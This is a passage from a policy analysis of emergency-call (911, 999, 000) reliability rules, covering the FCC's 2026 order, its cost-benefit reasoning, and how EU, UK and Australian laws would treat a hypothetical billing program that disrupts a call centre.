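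The FCC does not count outages by where they began, so it based its finding on named cases and on reports from state officials and NENA. Those reports agree with one another, and several come from officials who dealt with the failures.

Other companies were arguably covered by the 2013 rules, which included the "functional equivalent" of the older equipment, but they argued that their new equipment was not equivalent.

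### The companies the 2026 order adds

All three commissioners approved the new order, according to the FCC (2026). The order defines a covered service mainly as any 911 service whose failure would stop or hinder live calls on their way to a call centre. It then lists such services, with limits meant to spare smaller companies.

| Service added or made explicit | Limit |
|---|---|
| Networks and routing services that 911 authorities use for NG911 | Routing suppliers must serve the authority directly |
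| Location services | Must serve at least two carriers |
| Gateways between telephone and internet formats | Must serve at least two carriers, except gateways at the call-centre end |
| Major internet transport, which mixes 911 with other calls | Interstate lines of at least 2.5 gigabits per second, serving at least two other carriers |
| Aggregation of 911 calls | Must serve at least two other carriers, at any capacity |
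| Links between emergency networks in different states | None |

Verizon and Lumen objected that a transport company may not know whether it carries 911 calls. The FCC replied that companies this large can ask their customers. That is a fair answer, but Verizon and Lumen were also admitting that a company could have been essential to 911 for years without knowing it.

The capacity limit is harder to defend. The FCC first proposed 155 megabits per second, then raised it about sixteenfold after carriers complained of the cost in rural areas. But 911 calls use very little capacity. Pennsylvania's network handled close to 800 calls an hour over one weekend. If each lasted three minutes, about 40 were in progress at once. At roughly 0.1 megabits per second each, they used about 4 megabits per second in total. A line far below the limit could therefore carry a whole state's emergency calls. The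 rule for aggregators covers such a line if it carries only 911 calls, but not if it also carries ordinary calls. States may regulate smaller lines themselves.

### Standards for cables, power and alarms

The order sets three standards, and companies need to meet only those that fit their equipment. Networks that carry 911 calls should reroute them automatically over lines and equipment in different places. Location services, gateways and routing services should have continuous power and switch automatically to a distant backup. All of these systems should have automatic alarms. A company may use another method if it can show that the method reduces the risk enough.

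The FCC had proposed that companies "eliminate" all single points of failure on these routes. Intrado answered that internet traffic is routed automatically, so calls sent over separate lines may end up on the same cable, one that neither supplier knows about. The final rule instead calls for companies to "reasonably mitigate" the risk. They remain responsible for lines they lease. If the owner of a leased line will not disclose the line's route, the company must describe how it tried to find out.

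These standards deal best with cut cables and power failures, and poorly with software faults. NENA at first asked for a software standard and called software defects "the single most common cause of NG9-1-1 failure", because identical software throughout a network can fail everywhere at once. It later withdrew the request and asked for a separate investigation. The FCC agreed that the danger was real, but postponed any rule and assigned an advisory committee to study the problem. It also declined to add a cybersecurity standard. A company could therefore meet all three standards with two distant routing centres that run the same faulty program.

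### Fewer filings and a distant deadline

Companies no longer certify every year. They file once and update the filing within 90 days of discovering a material change, unless they have fixed the problem by then. They report by state instead of listing the arrangements for every call centre, which used to take thousands of lines. In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC chairman presented the lighter paperwork as a counterpart to the wider scope.

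The FCC was probably right to drop the annual filings, since a company with an unchanged network had to send in much the same data each year. The new system relies more heavily on companies to notice material changes. A company that wrongly thought a change would have no impact, as Nokia did with Optus's firewall, would see no reason to update its filing. The FCC also declined to require outside audits.

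The rules took effect in August 2026, but companies have until 18 months after a later notice that federal officials have approved the new forms to comply, so the deadline cannot fall before early 2028. Newly covered companies must identify themselves within six months of that notice. In the meantime, companies already covered must keep meeting the 2013 standards but need not file annual certificates.

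State, territorial and tribal 911 authorities can obtain the filings if they agree to keep them confidential, and a company must respond within 14 days. A county has to go through its state, which may share what the county needs to know.

The FCC is also considering rules on whether emergency networks in different states can exchange calls. Comments on that proposal closed in September (FCC, 2026). According to Law360's *911 Providers Push FCC For Uniform Next-Gen Framework*, emergency response organisations want 911 authorities to lead this work and are against separate federal testing mandates.

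### Whether the cost is worth it

The FCC expects the order to cost companies about $3 million a year, plus a one-time $2.1 million. The largest item is backup transport, at $120,000 a year for each of 15 companies. The FCC values preventing one death at $14.2 million, a figure from the US Department of Transportation, and argues that the benefit of saving one life a year would far exceed the cost. At that value, saving one life every four or five years would cover the annual cost.

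That is a break-even point, not an estimate of benefits. The FCC does not say how many deaths 911 outages cause, and its staff found no sign of any in the 2014 outage, when more than 6,600 calls failed. But the Optus outage, with only 455 failed call attempts, has been linked to two deaths. Large outages would probably not be harmless for five years in a row.

The order's cost estimates are also inconsistent. Its summary puts the total cost of reporting on links between networks at $200,000 once and $260,000 a year, but a later paragraph gives the same amounts "per entity", for about 25 companies. This looks like a drafting error, since the companies only have to write one report. If the later paragraph were right, the whole order would cost about $9 million a year, which is still less than the value placed on one life.

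Companies' estimates were much higher than the FCC's $3 million. Lumen estimated $10 million for two local calling areas, and Intrado estimated $75 million in labour. Both estimates were for the original proposal, before the FCC dropped the requirement to eliminate single points of failure and made clear that internet-based companies need no annual audits, so they do not show that $3 million is wrong. But the FCC's estimate depends on only 15 companies needing new lines, and ten of those are transport and aggregation companies whose practices the FCC said it had been unable to see.

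Carriers also argued that the order was unnecessary because other rules already require them to deliver 911 calls. The FCC answered, persuasively, that those rules let it punish a carrier after calls have failed, while reliability standards apply before an outage.

### What the order would have reached

| What failed | Would the order apply? |
|---|---|
| Intrado's call counter, 2014 | Yes, and automatic switching to Miami could have shortened the outage, but no standard deals with the counter itself |
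| Massachusetts firewall, 2024 | Yes, because it belonged to the emergency network, though a faulty setting is not something the standards address directly |
| Fibre between carriers and the emergency network | Yes, if the line meets the limits |
| AT&T's mobile network, 2024 | No, because AT&T was carrying its own customers' calls; separate rules apply |
| Location services in several states, June 2026 | Perhaps, depending on which component failed |
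| Dispatch computers that ran CrowdStrike | No, because the calls had already arrived |
| Suffolk County's network | No, because a government ran it |

The order does not mention login directories, but a county's directory falls outside it for two reasons. First, governments that run their own 911 systems are exempt. Second, the network still delivers calls when dispatchers cannot sign in, even though they cannot use their computers. If a private company ran the directory, the exemption would no longer apply, but the second reason still would. The same reasoning excludes dispatch software, staff rosters and the utility billing program. The FCC also left out mapping data, because it is not involved in live calls, and general internet lines, which the agency wants companies to use as backups.

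### A billing program under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems by their intended use. Its strictest duties short of a ban apply to "high-risk" systems, whose suppliers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and test for accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems include those that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and those that dispatch police, fire or ambulance crews or decide their priority. They also include AI intended as a safety component in running roads, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity.

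Suppose a European phone company uses an AI program to decide which customers to cut off for not paying, and the program wrongly suspends a call centre's lines. The program does not classify emergency calls or send crews, so the first category does not apply.

The second category comes closer to covering the billing program. Public phone networks count as digital infrastructure under the EU directive the Act relies on. The Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or one whose failure endangers people's health and safety. On its own, the second half of that definition could include the billing program, because its failure leaves callers without help.

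Two other parts of the Act support the opposite conclusion. The category covers only AI *intended* to be used as a safety component, and the intention is judged from the supplier's instructions, sales material and technical documents. The Act's preamble also describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people, such as water pressure monitors and fire alarm controls in data centres. A program sold to collect debts does not fit that description, so it would probably not be high-risk, however much damage it could do.

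The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. Guidelines can help with borderline cases but cannot add a new category. The Commission can propose additions to the list through a separate procedure, but it would first need to know that billing programs were causing this kind of harm.

The Act would be more useful to a European emergency service buying AI to handle calls. A tool like the one in New Orleans, which decides whether a caller is reporting a known crash, would very likely count as high-risk. An assistant on a non-emergency line is harder to classify, since some people with emergencies will call that line anyway.

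The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 at the latest. A buyer should check the current text before relying on either date, and can write the same requirements into a contract whichever date applies.

### The register that EU financial firms keep

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025, requires every firm to keep a register of all its contracts for computer and communication services. The firm marks which contracts support a critical or important function, and for those it also records subcontractors that the service relies on. The register includes how hard a supplier would be to replace.

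Supervisors collect the registers and can see when many firms depend on the same company. In November 2025 they used the registers to name 19 suppliers as critical to the financial system, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. These suppliers now have their own European supervisor.

CrowdStrike was not among the 19, despite its faulty update the year before. But the register lists everything, so a bank that used CrowdStrike's software could have found the contract there and known within minutes that it was exposed. The register is weaker on links inside a firm. It would not show that a billing program written by the bank's own staff could overload the bank's login directory. The Act separately requires firms to map such links, as do the UK rules for financial firms.

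This law places no equivalent duty on emergency call centres. A county could still keep a similar register, since most of the columns would work in a spreadsheet.

### Designating suppliers in the United Kingdom

Britain's Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018 cover sectors such as energy, transport, health and drinking water. The health sector includes NHS ambulance trusts in England, but there is no sector for police control rooms, and separate telecommunications law governs BT's handling of 999 calls. The 2018 regulations do not let the regulator of an essential service directly regulate the companies that supply it.

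The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would change that. A regulator could designate a company as a critical supplier if the company directly supplies a regulated service, relies on computer systems to do so, and could cause disruption that significantly affects the economy or daily life. Even a very small company could be designated. The bill would also regulate larger companies that manage other organisations' computer systems.

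The ransomware attack on Advanced, a software company, in August 2022 supports the case for this power. It disrupted the NHS's 111 medical advice line, which is used across the country, and no regulator had designated Advanced as essential.

Regulators cannot designate critical suppliers until the bill is law and ministers have made the detailed regulations. Even then, they will miss companies whose importance is hidden, as everyone else does. They would find more of these companies if they first asked ambulance trusts for their supplier registers. Designation also requires direct supply, which would exclude a company like Intrado, whose part in Washington State's 911 service came through CenturyLink.

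### Australia regulates the result

Australian emergency-call law puts duties on phone companies and on Telstra as the operator that answers 000 calls. Phone companies must deliver emergency calls whatever equipment they use, so a legal list of critical equipment is unnecessary. The regulator could therefore take Optus to court even though Optus had rated its firewall as low-risk.

The weakness of such a duty is that it applies once calls have already failed. Changes made since the two Optus outages are meant to apply sooner. The rules that made carriers test emergency calls from November 2025 also require them to report outages quickly. In late 2025 Parliament gave legal powers to the Triple Zero Custodian, an official body that oversees the whole emergency-call system and can demand information from the companies in it. Until then, Optus, Telstra and the state ambulance services had each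 seen only part of the system. In September 2026 the Senate inquiry recommended that government take control of 000, which would go further but is not yet law.

The duty to carry calls would not have directly prevented medical alarms from overloading Telstra's databases in 2024. Telstra was accountable for the failure, but no one was required to warn it that thousands of alarms might reconnect at once.

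### How wide a definition should be

The fictional county's billing program, which overloads the login directory that dispatchers use, is a hard case under all these laws. In this example, a private company supplies the program.

| Law | What decides | Result for the billing program |
|---|---|---|
| FCC order | Effect on delivery of the call | Outside, since calls still arrive |
| EU AI Act | Intended use of AI | Outside, even if the program used AI |
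| EU financial rules | Contracts | On the register if the county were a bank, but marked as critical only if someone knew of the link |
| UK bill | A regulator's decision | Possible if the call centre were a regulated service and the regulator knew of the link |
| Australian rules | Duty to carry calls | Outside, since the duty falls on phone companies |

A wider definition would cover the program, but the usual objection is that it would also cover thousands of harmless ones. The cost would burden small suppliers most. The FCC's figure for backup transport, $120,000 a year, is minor for a national company, but for a hypothetical rural carrier with 2,000 customers it would be $60 per customer a year. Some small companies would stop serving emergency centres, leaving the centres dependent on fewer suppliers.

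Broad definitions also make it harder to set priorities. If a county labels 250 of its 300 systems critical, a technician can no longer use the label to decide what to restore first. Similarly, the FCC's old filings contained thousands of lines of detail, but the FCC could learn little from them about where the next outage would begin.

The argument against narrow definitions is that they reflect what people already believe to be important. The FCC's 2013 rules described the network of 2013 sensibly, but outages then began in the parts they left out. The FCC took 13 years to update them, although it had said several times that they would need updating.

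Lawmakers could resolve much of this disagreement by separating the duty to list a system from the duty to strengthen it. Listing a system takes a few minutes or hours, so the law can require it of almost everyone. Duplicate cables and distant backups are expensive, so the law should require them only for systems whose failure would stop the service. The EU's financial rules come closest to this arrangement. The FCC uses the same limits for both duties, so a transport company just below 2.5 gigabits per second has to do neither.

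Counties can act before the law changes, because the FCC leaves 911 authorities free to demand more in their contracts than its rules require. Brian Rosen, an NG911 engineer, told the commission that virtually all such contracts require a service to work 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year, but that failures lasting several hours are still common. A county would get more from a clause that lets it see the supplier's own dependencies and watch the switch to the backup every three months.
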